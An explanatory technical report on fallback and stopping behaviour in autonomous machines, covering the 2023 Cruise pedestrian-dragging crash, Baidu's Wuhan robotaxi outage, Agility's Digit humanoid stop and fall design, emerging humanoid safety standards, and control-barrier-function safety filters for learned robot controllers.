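Exponent found that the car could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes at 9 metres per second squared stops in 3.7 metres, which would have left about a third of a second for delays. The software took half a second to command braking. It had lost track of a person whom another car had just hit a few feet away, much as Uber's software had discarded the earlier positions of the woman in Tempe. It braked in response to an unidentified object in the road.

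Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that the crash would not have happened without the Nissan. But he argues that a robotaxi has to respond sensibly to dangers others create. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### A fallback based on the wrong picture

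The car drove on because Cruise had programmed it to seek what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that is supposed to reduce the risk of a crash. This is roughly a car's safe state. Koopman points out that, despite its name, the definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision or block an ambulance, so pulling over is often safer than staying there. San Francisco officials had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing emergency crews and traffic.

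Cruise had several fallbacks for different degrees of failure. A car with a moderate fault would pull over, while one that had lost its main driving functions entirely would brake to a stop in its lane. After a collision, the software chose a response based on how severe the impact seemed, what the car had hit and which side had made contact. The design allowed for some uncertainty, for example by treating an unidentified object as a possible pedestrian or cyclist.

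But the design did not protect against location errors. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified: the car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and got its own position wrong. Together, they led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop. The last error may have mattered a good deal, because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb and moving further would have achieved little.

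The first two errors arose because the car's body blocked its laser sensors' view of the area just in front of the bumper. The software classified the collision by where it had tracked objects just before the impact, and by then its tracking of the woman was unreliable. The fallback therefore used the same faulty information that had contributed to the collision. A separate backup controller would not have helped if it had used that information too. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not identify them.

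Exponent found no hardware or software faults, so even a high performance level would not have ruled out this accident. Cruise said this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. A fallback can evidently work for a long time before a situation arises where it is the wrong choice.

Koopman argues that the car should have needed permission from a remote operator before it moved again. A restart interlock like those on factory robots would have enforced this. Cruise had staff in Arizona for this kind of help, and they connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car had restarted after a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. On a public road, waiting for permission would block a lane while a person looks at the cameras, but that seems reasonable after a collision with something the software cannot identify.

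The car finally stopped because the woman's body resisted its movement and a wheel slipped. The software registered that it could no longer control the car's motion properly and switched to a more restrictive fallback, but did not detect that anyone was underneath. Without that switch, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. This simple check of the car's own motion worked after a much more complex interpretation of the scene had failed, although the car took five seconds to stop after the wheel first spun.

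### The consequences for Cruise

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. According to Cruise, one reason was that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by that morning. They relied on a video to show regulators the dragging and did not mention it themselves, but a poor internet connection probably kept some regulators from seeing the video properly. The firm found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead the regulators.

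NHTSA opened an investigation, and a safety recall followed. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the chief executive resigned and that Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff. The official response thus concerned the company's honesty as well as the car. Regulators cannot assess a fallback if the company does not tell them what the car did after it first stopped.

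### When a whole fleet stops

A fallback that is acceptable for one car can cause new problems when many cars use it at once. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Nobody was hurt, but some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. One passenger saw a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

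This kind of help is easy to provide as long as cars break down independently. Singh reports in *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* that Baidu's Wuhan fleet has more than 1,000 cars, though the Los Angeles Times says hundreds. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs 20 minutes of help once a month, at random times. On average, fewer than one car would need help at any moment. But if 100 cars stop together and ten crews each take 20 minutes per car, the last passengers wait more than three hours.

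Failures in a fleet are often not independent, because the cars may share software, maps and a network. In December 2025, a power cut stopped many San Francisco cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. A day after the Wuhan malfunction, Baidu had not explained it, so it is unclear whether the cars stopped by design or failed. Either way, passengers on the ring road were sitting in stationary cars in fast traffic, and the cars that might have picked them up had stopped too.

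## Digit, a warehouse humanoid that can fall when stopped

Digit, the warehouse humanoid from Agility Robotics, has to keep moving its legs to stay upright, so unlike a robotaxi, it can fall over if a stop is badly designed. Agility has rebuilt the robot's safety system several times, partly for this reason. In September 2026 it unveiled Digit 5, the first version it intends for work near people without barriers.

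### From a remote button to an onboard computer

According to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the only safety function up to the third generation of Digit was a remote emergency stop, so a person had to see the danger and press a button. Agility then added an external safety controller that communicated with the robot. This created a new hazard, because Digit would fall if the communication failed.

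The company does not explain the mechanism, but stopping the robot whenever a signal is lost, as with the laser scanner, would produce this result. A balancing robot that cuts its motors when it loses a signal falls even if the dropout itself was harmless.

The next design put a safety PLC on the robot to step in if the main control system has a software bug or makes a bad decision. Agility Robotics presented it in March 2025, together with a category 1 stop, an emergency stop button on the robot and a wireless pendant (a handheld control unit) with a second button. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, pressing the emergency stop triggers the category 1 stop, and a lost connection now does too.

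Even with these additions, Agility did not consider Digit safe enough to work beside people. Every Digit in the field has operated inside a workcell, an area enclosed by physical barriers that protect people from the robot's falls and moving arms. In 2023 a Digit collapsed while stacking boxes at the ProMat trade show, and Agility shared the video, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics share their thoughts on falling bots*. Inside a workcell, such a collapse delays work and may break some parts.

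But workcells take up a lot of floor space. In Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026), Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, says a customer cannot put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs a "10-by-20" set of plexiglass walls. If he means feet, the walls would enclose about 2,800 square metres in total. They would also keep the robots out of the aisles where people work, and working in those aisles is the main reason to give a robot legs and a human shape.

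### The safety network and the PL d claim

Digit's onboard PLC communicates with the rest of the robot over EtherCAT, an industrial network that links controllers with motors and sensors. Safety messages use a protocol called FailSafe over EtherCAT, which adds a checksum and a connection number to each message. If a message is damaged, comes from the wrong sender or doesn't arrive before the receiver's timer runs out, the receiver switches to a response that the designers chose in advance. Because the protocol detects the network's errors, the network can use ordinary equipment.

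However, the protocol cannot deliver a message over a broken cable. Digit's earlier falls show that the choice of response matters a great deal. The PLC can command a controlled stop if it loses contact with a pendant, but if it loses contact with the motors in the left leg, its commands can't reach them and a controlled stop may be impossible.

In the 2025 announcement, Agility says that a safety PLC provides safety functions that meet PL d, which allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. This claim covers the electronics that trigger a stop. Whether Digit remains standing during the stop also depends on its balance sensors, joint sensors, motors, battery and balancing software, any of which can fail.

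Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the PLC fails dangerously once in five million hours, people cause the robot to stop once an hour, and the balancing software fails in one stop out of 10,000. The robot would then fall about once every 10,000 hours, 500 times as often as the PLC fails dangerously.

### Why cutting the power is dangerous

techAU reports that Digit 5 weighs 129 kilograms and is 1.81 metres tall. The calculations below are illustrative. They assume that its centre of mass is 0.95 metres above the floor and treat the robot as an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the ankle.

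If Digit 5's centre of mass fell 0.95 metres to the floor, the 129-kilogram robot would release about 1.2 kilojoules. The real figure is slightly lower, because the centre of mass stays above the floor even when the robot is lying down. At a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, Digit 5 has only about 93 joules of kinetic energy, so a fall releases roughly 13 times as much energy as walking into someone at that speed could. If the robot fell like a stiff, uniform pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7.3 metres per second. Bending knees would reduce this speed, and the floor and the robot's joints would absorb some of the energy, but a person underneath could still be severely injured.

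The fall is slow at first and then speeds up. For small angles, the lean θ (theta) follows this equation, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h the height of the centre of mass:

θ″ = (g/h)·θ

If the robot starts at rest with a lean of θ₀, its lean after t seconds is θ₀·cosh(3.2·t), where 3.2 per second is the approximate square root of g/h. The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, soon grows almost exponentially. The table is for a robot that starts with a lean of 5 degrees and has no motor control.

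| Time without control | Lean |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5.3° |
| 0.3 s | 7.5° |
| 0.5 s | 13° |
| 0.7 s | 24° |
| 0.9 s | 45° |

In the linear model, the lean grows ninefold in 0.9 seconds and tenfold in 0.93. The model overstates the tipping force by 11% at 45 degrees, so a real pendulum would take slightly longer.

The robot loses the ability to recover without a step much earlier than this. Engineers describe this limit with the capture point, the place on the floor where the robot would have to put its weight to come to rest. In this model, the capture point's distance from the ankle is the centre of mass's horizontal distance from the ankle, plus the centre of mass's speed divided by 3.2. If the foot extends 12 centimetres in front of the ankle, the robot can recover with its feet planted only while the capture point is within those 12 centimetres.

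At a 5-degree lean, the capture point is 8.3 centimetres in front of the ankle. Without control, the capture point reaches 12 centimetres after 0.115 seconds, while the robot's lean increases by less than half a degree. The signal path in the Siemens cell took 65 to 120 milliseconds, so a rescue command sent from outside the robot could arrive too late while the robot still looked upright.

Brakes would not solve the problem either. If they locked every joint in mid-stride, Digit's rigid body would still be moving forward at walking speed. With its centre of mass above the ankle and 12 centimetres of foot in front of the ankle, it would tip over at any speed above about 0.39 metres per second.

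### Digit 5 and the decision to sit

Agility's goal for Digit 5 is what it calls cooperative safety. Melonee Wise, then the company's chief product officer, told Tech Briefs (2025) that in cooperative work a person and a robot share a space but do not touch the same things, whereas in collaborative work they can handle the same part at the same time. She said there were then "zero" cooperatively safe humanoids.

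She also explained why the method used on mobile warehouse robots is not enough for a humanoid. Those robots keep their distance from everything and stop when something comes too close, but a humanoid has to touch things to be useful. A laser scanner that stops the robot for any object inside its field would stop it for the shelf it is supposed to unload, so the monitor has to distinguish people from shelves and bins.

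Digit 5 uses AI and several sensors to detect people, and signals with lights and sounds when it is about to move. It can move around a person, stop or sit down, and techAU reports that a separate safety controller triggers these responses if someone gets too close. According to TecnoAndroid, Digit 5 moves aside or stands still for someone at a distance, and may fold its legs and sit if the person comes very close. In the same article, Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, says the response depends on the kind of human presence the robot has detected, and contrasts this with robots that simply switch off and need a restart.

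If sitting lowers the robot's centre of mass to 0.45 metres, the energy available for a fall drops from 1.2 to about 0.57 kilojoules. If the seated robot is stable without power, the safety controller can cut the motors and complete a category 1 stop. A standing robot that needs its motors to balance can only hold a category 2 stop, and a flat battery or a failed motor would end that stop.

But sitting takes time. If Digit 5 needs two seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time. The robot also needs somewhere to sit, and its knees or hips may move into a person's space. Lifting a load, which can weigh up to 22.7 kilograms, shifts the robot's balance and complicates sitting further. If someone steps out from between two racks a metre away, an immediate halt may be the only response that helps.

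### Balance control inside the safety function

Digit 5's safety controller can command the robot to sit, but a balancing program has to carry out the command. The safety function therefore includes part of the complex control system, a problem Digit 5 shares with the Siemens humanoid.

Agility does not say which program performs the stop. If it is the learned balance controller described earlier, the same fault could cause an emergency and then disrupt the stop. For example, if the network responds wrongly to a slippery patch and the robot begins to topple, the safety controller would detect the lean and command a controlled stop, but the same network would have to carry it out.

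A Simplex design would add a separate, simpler backup controller for stopping and sitting. If this controller only had to work from a quiet standing position, it could be small enough to verify, but its recoverable region would also be small. Delay shrinks that region as it does in the Simplex example, because the capture point grows exponentially, like the tilt. Suppose the faulty controller can push the robot outwards until the backup takes over. With a total delay of 0.04 seconds, the monitor must switch when the capture point is 9.1 centimetres in front of the ankle. With a delay of 0.12 seconds, the threshold falls to 4.3 centimetres, and above 0.22 seconds no threshold is safe.

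A walking robot exceeds these limits constantly. At 0.4 metres per second, with the body directly above the ankle, the capture point is already past the toes. The backup controller would have to make the robot take at least one step, which would require data on where the floor is, whether a pallet is in the way and which foot is carrying the weight. Each addition makes the backup larger and harder to verify.

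Agility could instead keep one balance controller and gather strong evidence that its stops work. This would avoid duplicating the most difficult software on the robot. But any change to that controller would then be a change to a safety function, which would complicate the over-the-air updates Agility wants to make.

A rule never to cut the power would also be wrong. A humanoid with a failed joint sensor may thrash its limbs, and a sit command would rely on the faulty sensor. Cutting the power and letting the robot collapse may be less dangerous, particularly if nobody is within reach. The monitor would therefore have to check whether the balance controller still works before choosing between a controlled stop and a power cut.

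Keeping people farther away can make a failed stop less harmful. A falling robot can hit someone up to about 1.8 metres away, or about 2.2 metres if its arms are raised. If the robot could realistically fall during the stop, the engineer has to add this reach to the distance a person covers while the robot stops. With the two-second sit, the total is 5 metres or more, which is too much for a shared aisle. According to Claims Journal, legged humanoids are less predictable and pose a greater risk near people than similar wheeled machines. A heavy wheeled base with a low centre of mass would avoid much of the problem, but the robot would lose the ability to handle stairs and uneven floors.

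### Learning to fall

Once a fall is unavoidable, a controller can still influence how the robot lands. *SafeFall* (2025) describes a small neural network that predicts when a humanoid can no longer recover. A second network then takes over from the normal controller and moves the body to protect vulnerable parts such as the head and hands. Compared with unprotected falls on a Unitree G1, the method reduced peak contact forces by 68.3%, peak joint torques by 78.4%, and collisions involving vulnerable parts by 99.3%. In *Robot Crash Course* (2025), Disney Research trained a two-legged robot to fall softly and finish in a pose the user selects.

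These methods are structured like a safety monitor with a backup controller, but both parts of SafeFall are learned, which raises the same verification problem. The methods also aim mainly to protect the robot. A robot that falls without damaging its head or hands may still land on a person, and one that stretches out an arm to break its fall covers more floor. The direction of the fall probably matters more to a bystander than the peak force on the robot's shoulder.

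The results may not carry over to a much heavier machine. A G1 weighs about 35 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 0.7 metres high, it releases about 240 joules in a fall, a fifth of the figure for Digit 5. A controlled fall can spread this energy over more time and more of the body, but it cannot eliminate most of it.

### Stop signals from outside the robot

In October 2026 Agility went back to an external safety system, this time in addition to the onboard one. Agility Robotics' *Agility and FORT Robotics Announce Strategic Partnership to Advance Humanoid Robot Safety* describes a memorandum of understanding with FORT Robotics, which makes safety equipment for machines. The plan consists of a safety pendant, communications on the robot and an interface called the Offboard Safety Bridge, which connects Digit with safety systems elsewhere in the building. The two companies have yet to negotiate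 definitive agreements.

The pendant holds Digit's tablet and adds an emergency stop and an enabling device, a switch that a person must hold down for the robot to move. It is mainly for setup, maintenance and unexpected situations, when someone may have to stand closer to the robot than usual. Digit 5 operates by itself during normal work, so the pendant cannot replace automatic detection.

The bridge could cover gaps in the robot's view. For example, a light curtain across the end of an aisle could report a person whom a rack hides from Digit's sensors, and the robot could begin to slow down before they met. This arrangement resembles the earlier one, in which a lost connection made Digit fall, but the onboard safety controller can now respond to a lost connection with a controlled stop.

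Keeping people safe around many humanoids in one busy building is also a challenge, as Koetsier (2026) notes in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*. If all the robots depend on the same bridge and it fails, they may all sit down at once, much as Baidu's robotaxis all stopped in Wuhan. Sitting down is better than falling, but seated robots could block aisles and emergency exits. The designers will have to decide how long each robot may continue on its own sensors after it loses the signal.

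### What Agility has shown so far

Agility's statements about Digit 5 mostly concern its design. The company says it engineered the robot for cooperatively safe work, and Velagapudi told TecnoAndroid that the safety case, the documented argument that the robot is safe enough, was still being developed. He said the robot uses several types of vision-based sensors but declined to name the exact ones. The company's announcements give the payload and charging time, but not the detection rate, reaction time, stopping distance, or how often the robot falls when it stops or sits.

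Independent certification is also still to come. In October 2026 Agility Robotics announced that NVIDIA, which supplies the robot's computers and part of its safety software, would help evaluate that software "ahead of final third-party certification". NVIDIA has a commercial interest in the product, so the later third-party assessment will be stronger evidence.

An earlier Digit underwent some outside review. Deploid lists a November 2025 report that Agility had secured an "OSHA-recognized" safety approval (OSHA is the American workplace safety regulator). The approval came ten months before the company unveiled Digit 5, so it cannot establish that the new human detection works. Previous models have logged more than 65,000 hours, but they worked behind barriers, so those hours cannot establish it either.

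Agility has accepted in principle that better evidence is needed. Its co-founder, Shelton (2026), told a US Senate subcommittee that safety often lags behind technical ability and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data". For Digit 5, useful data would include tests with people who crouch, carry boxes or step out from behind racks, and tests that stop the robot at every phase of its stride while it carries a full load.

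Digit 5's schedule has slipped. eWeek's *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* reported that first deliveries would come in December 2026, and OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus* reported a target of early 2027 for full commercial availability. Agility now expects early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. Barriers will remain in use for some time, because Agility Robotics (2026) says GXO's two new sites will start with Digit 4 in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 later.

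The company has strong financial reasons not to let the date slip much further. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, reports a $140 million operating loss in 2025 on sales of $1.8 million, and a plan for around 800 Digit 5 robots in 2027. At the highest failure rate PL d allows, a fleet of that size working 20 hours a day would have nearly six dangerous failures a year, not counting missed detections or lost balance.

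### Standards for robots that balance

Existing standards do not fully cover robots like Digit. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the proposal for a new standard, explains that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of a robot moving from place to place, and ISO 13482, which covers service robots, does not address industrial workplaces.

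The draft standard ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition doesn't depend on the number of legs, so it includes two-wheeled balancing robots. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover a Digit in a shop or a home. It also excludes loads that are themselves dangerous, such as acids and molten metal. A second part will cover how a customer integrates the robot into a particular workplace.

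The standard reached the committee draft stage in 2026, in which committee members review the text. A wider vote by ISO's member countries is still to come. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a company in the working group, says that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That points to publication around mid-2028, after the planned general release of Digit 5. In July 2025, Wise gave Automation World a more cautious estimate of completion within four years.

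According to Novanta, the group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This seems sensible while designs differ so much, because a rule that every humanoid must sit when stopped, for example, could exclude a better method not yet invented. But an outcome such as "the robot shall not fall during a protective stop" still needs a test method, including how many stops to try and from which positions.

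In North America, industry experts are drafting a technical report, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, on the safety of the same kind of robot. A technical report generally offers guidance and is not a standard. Agility contributes to both this report and ISO 25785-1, for which it supplies the project leader in the American delegation. Its experience with falls is valuable there, but it also has an interest in rules that its own product can meet.

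Such standards are voluntary, so Agility can sell Digit 5 before they appear, but it still has to comply with the law in each market. In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation takes effect in early 2027, shortly before the robot's planned release. According to techAU, Agility expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark, a manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements.

Until there is an agreed standard, much depends on how seriously each company takes its own safety engineers. In November 2025, Figure's former head of product safety sued the company in a federal court in California. According to CNBC's report on the complaint, he alleged that Figure had dismissed him days after he raised his most direct safety concerns. He also alleged that he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut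 a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also accused Figure of gutting a safety plan it had presented to investors. Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. His claims were untested when he filed them, and Figure's reply did not come with published force measurements that would let outsiders judge the claim about skull fractures.

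## Safety filters on humanoids with learned controllers

Digit 5 interrupts its work when it stops or sits down for a person. A safety filter lets a robot keep working by changing only the unsafe commands. Many recent filters for humanoids and other robots with learned controllers use a control barrier function, a formula that limits how quickly the robot may approach danger.

### Finding the nearest safe command

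A control barrier function assigns a number h to every state of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative in unsafe states. The filter lets h fall, but only at a limited rate:

rate of change of h ≥ −a·h

Here a is a positive constant that the engineer chooses. The robot may approach the boundary quickly when it is far away, but the permitted approach speed shrinks with h and reaches zero at the boundary. The definition also requires that in every safe state, the robot can carry out at least one command that meets this condition. Otherwise h is not a valid control barrier function and the guarantee fails.

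In each control cycle, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. It looks for the command u that minimises |u − u₀|² while meeting the condition, where u₀ is the primary controller's command. If u₀ already meets the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

If a humanoid must stay at least 0.5 metres from a person at distance d, then h = d − 0.5. With a = 2 per second, the robot may approach a stationary person at no more than 2(d − 0.5) metres per second. At 1.0 metre the limit is 1.0 metre per second, so the filter cuts a commanded approach speed of 1.5 to 1.0. It does not change a sideways speed of 0.4 in the same command, because sideways motion does not bring the robot closer at that moment. If the robot keeps approaching at the limit, h shrinks by 63% every half second, from 0.50 metres to 0.18 and then 0.07, but never reaches zero.

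If the person instead walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the gap between them may shrink by only 1.0 metre per second when they are 1.0 metre apart, so the nearest valid command is a retreat at 0.6 metres per second. At 0.5 metres, the robot would have to retreat as fast as the person walks. A humanoid that can step backwards at only 0.3 metres per second has no valid command once the person is closer than 1.15 metres, and half a second later the two are 0.5 metres apart. Starting the retreat earlier would only delay this, because someone who keeps walking always catches a slower robot. The designer has to accept a weaker definition of safety, such as passive safety, where the robot only has to be at rest on contact.

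A sensing delay makes the filter act on an outdated distance measurement. If the reading is 0.2 seconds old and a person is walking at 1.6 metres per second towards a standing robot, a reading of 1.0 metre means the true distance is 0.68 metres. The filter then commands a retreat at 0.6 metres per second when the robot needs to retreat at 1.24.

When the person is stationary, the effect of the delay depends on a. Suppose the robot approaches at 1.5 metres per second and can change speed instantly. With a = 2, the filter begins to slow the robot at a reading of 1.25 metres, and the robot comes less than a millimetre closer than the 0.5-metre minimum. With a = 5, the filter permits full speed until the reading falls to 0.8 metres, when the true distance is already 0.5 metres. The robot then comes within 0.35 metres of the person before it backs away. An engineer can compensate by subtracting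 from the reading the distance that the person and the robot could have covered during the delay, as in the protective distance formula for laser scanners.

### A filter above a walking controller

Learned walking controllers often take a speed and a turning rate as input and compute the joint movements. *SHIELD* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) places a filter above such a controller on a Unitree G1 humanoid. The filter changes the speed commands, and the walking controller still controls the joints.

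The filter treats the robot as a point that moves exactly as commanded, but a real humanoid does not. Yang and colleagues therefore recorded about six minutes of walking and trained a neural network to predict the average error and its spread. The filter corrects the command for the average error and adds a margin for the spread. It runs 100 times a second, and the network updates its prediction about every 1.2 seconds.

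In hardware tests, the G1 had to walk past fixed obstacles without touching them, using its own sensors. Without a filter, it followed its planned path and did not fully clear the obstacle. A standard barrier-function filter, which did not account for walking errors, either let the robot hit the obstacle or made it take almost twice as long to arrive. With SHIELD, the robot got past. Outdoors, a person with a joystick steered the robot straight at pedestrians, and it avoided them. Yang and colleagues do not count the collisions or attempts, so the tests show that the method can work on a real humanoid but not how often it fails.

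The mathematical guarantee limits the probability that the robot leaves the safe region within a short window, which in the simulations was ten steps of 0.01 seconds. The limits for successive windows add up, and an hour contains 36,000 windows, so a limit of one in a million per window becomes 3.6% per hour. PL d, which covers only equipment failures, allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours. The real risk is probably lower than 3.6%, because violations in the simulations stayed well below the chosen limit. But the proof covers only one obstacle, and Yang and colleagues leave multiple obstacles to future work.

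### Protecting the whole body

SHIELD controls where the robot stands, but a humanoid can also hit someone with an elbow. *SPARK* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a toolkit for testing humanoid safety filters, argues that the filter has to model each limb separately. If 20 spheres represent the body, ten obstacles produce 200 distances to check, and possible collisions between the robot's own parts add as many as 190 more. Each distance adds a constraint on the robot's movement.

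These constraints can conflict. Suppose the humanoid from the example stands in an aisle with a rack 0.6 metres behind it when a person walking at 1.6 metres per second comes within 0.6 metres of its front. The robot must retreat at 1.4 metres per second to satisfy the constraint for the person, but the constraint for the rack limits it to 0.2, so no command satisfies both.

Sun and colleagues compared five filters on a simulated G1 that had to reach targets among floating spheres. Their safety score runs from 0 to 1. A 1-centimetre overlap with an obstacle scores about 0.61, and a 2-centimetre overlap scores about 0.14. The barrier-function filter averaged 0.98 among ten stationary obstacles but only 0.37 among ten moving ones. A variant that applies the same limit only once the robot is too close scored 0.98 and 0.94 in the same two tests. When the pelvis was fixed so that the robot could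 not step away, the best filter scored 0.53 among moving obstacles.

Ghosh, Sowa and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters*, repeated one of these simulated tests with different numbers of obstacles. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed. The table gives the number of simulation steps in which the robot overlapped an obstacle.

| Filter | Rule | 5 obstacles | 15 obstacles | 30 obstacles |
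|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Always limits the rate of approach | 0 | 35 | 106 |
| Sublevel safe set | Applies the same limit only when too close | 0 | 164 | 136 |
| Sliding mode | Reacts only to the most dangerous constraint | 0 | 168 | 96 |
| Safe set algorithm | Requires a minimum rate of retreat when too close | 166 | 314 | 294 |
| Potential field | Pushes the closest point of the robot away | 0 | 258 | 646 |

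No filter was best throughout, and sensor errors changed the ranking again. The potential field method became much worse when Ghosh and colleagues added random errors to the distances, yet it had the fewest collisions when they delayed the readings. These results come from one task and few repetitions, so they are weak evidence about which filter to choose, though better evidence that a good score in an uncluttered simulation does not carry over to a crowded one.

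Some runs also produced repeated "No Solution" messages, which suggests that the filter could not find a valid command. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure how often this happened, though that rate may be the most important number for a safety engineer. Jäger and colleagues explain that these filters look only one step ahead, so they can let a robot move into a state where no valid command remains. The guarantee can also fail if the solver takes too long. Jäger and colleagues describe constructing a valid barrier function for a complicated machine with limited motors as an open problem.

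The filter therefore needs a fallback. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), the filter searches near the original command for a safe one, up to a fixed number of steps. If it finds none, it hands control to a fallback policy. This combines a filter with a Simplex-style switch. But the fallback policy is itself learned, so it is hard to verify.

The SPARK simulations do not test balance, because they treat the legs as a base that glides over the floor. On a real humanoid, the filter can upset the robot's balance. In the example with a = 2, the filter makes a robot approaching at 1.0 metre per second slow down at 2 metres per second squared. But under the earlier pendulum assumptions for Digit 5, a robot with its weight above the ankle can slow down at only about 1.2 metres per second squared without taking a step.

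A filter that changes joint commands directly may also cancel the hip or ankle movement that was keeping the robot upright. The motors' torque limits rule out some of the commands the filter would allow. Near the boundary, small changes in the measurements can switch the correction on and off rapidly, which Jäger and colleagues say makes the motion jerky and wears out the motors. Yang and colleagues smooth their distance function to reduce a similar oscillation that occurs when the nearest obstacle changes.

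### Filters on vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It has no explicit list of obstacles for a filter to use, so the filter has to create one. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, do this with a plug-in layer called AEGIS, which needs no retraining of the model. They tested it on a Franka robot arm, not a humanoid. AEGIS works in four steps:

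1. A separate vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. An object detector and depth cameras locate that object in three dimensions.
3. The software wraps the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids.
4. A barrier-function filter corrects the gripper's motion to keep the ellipsoids apart.

The simulated test had 1,600 episodes, with everyday objects placed near the target or directly in the arm's path. The model π0.5 completed 17.1% of episodes without a collision on its own and 68.9% with the AEGIS filter. Task success also rose overall, partly because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then hid the target. On the longest tasks, though, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

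Calculating the correction took 0.356 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, about 1/47 of the time the π0.5 model needed. This figure appears to exclude the running time of the separate model that names the obstacle. Hu and colleagues also tried two tasks on a physical arm. The unfiltered model hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but they give no success rates.

Nearly a third of the simulated episodes contained a collision, although Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle. The proof assumes that the software has identified the right object and enclosed all of it, but the software sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. One cleaning step discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's centre, which could remove a handle or a spout. Other parts of the arm also hit things, because the filter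 constrains only the gripper.

Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, ran AEGIS on different simulated tasks and got a much less favourable result. They propose a rival method, so they have a stake in the outcome.

| Test | Model | Task success without and with AEGIS | Contact without and with AEGIS |
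|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | π0.5 | 57.8% and 67.5% | Collisions in 82.9% and 31.1% of episodes |
| Cui and colleagues | π0.5 | 66.0% and 49.1% | Contact cost of 47.8 and 29.0 |
| Cui and colleagues | π0 | 47.5% and 44.9% | Contact cost of 10.6 and 6.3 |

AEGIS reduced contact in both studies, but in the second it often did so by preventing the robot from finishing. In one task, the robot had to pick up an onion among bottles. The model kept moving the gripper toward the onion, and the filter kept pushing it away from the bottles, and therefore from the onion, until time ran out. A stronger filter would not help, because the model would keep outputting the same movement. Hu and colleagues saw a related problem. Their filter sometimes lifted the arm to heights that were rare in the model's training data, and the model then behaved erratically.

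*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) builds the barrier constraints into how the model generates movements, and applies them to a whole planned trajectory instead of the next step. This may prevent some of these dead ends, but the check is harder to isolate because it runs inside the component it is supposed to check.

### Policies that rely on their filter

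Cui and colleagues instead use the filter to train the model. During training, the model stays in control while the filter, which has exact positions from the simulator, records the corrections it would have made. The model learns from the useful corrections and from its own successful actions. After training, π0.5 succeeded in 74.5% of attempts without a filter and π0 in 54.4%, with contact costs only slightly higher than with AEGIS. But nothing then checks the model's commands for mistakes.

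The filter can also stay on while the policy learns. This prevents accidents during training, but the policy may come to rely on the filter's corrections, as some of the pendulum networks of Phan and colleagues did. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues studied this with 880 policies trained on three simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three. They ran each finished policy 100 times with and without its monitor. The table gives their results for one learning algorithm and a monitor that switches to a backup controller.

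| Task | Penalty for each override in training | Success with monitor | Success without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
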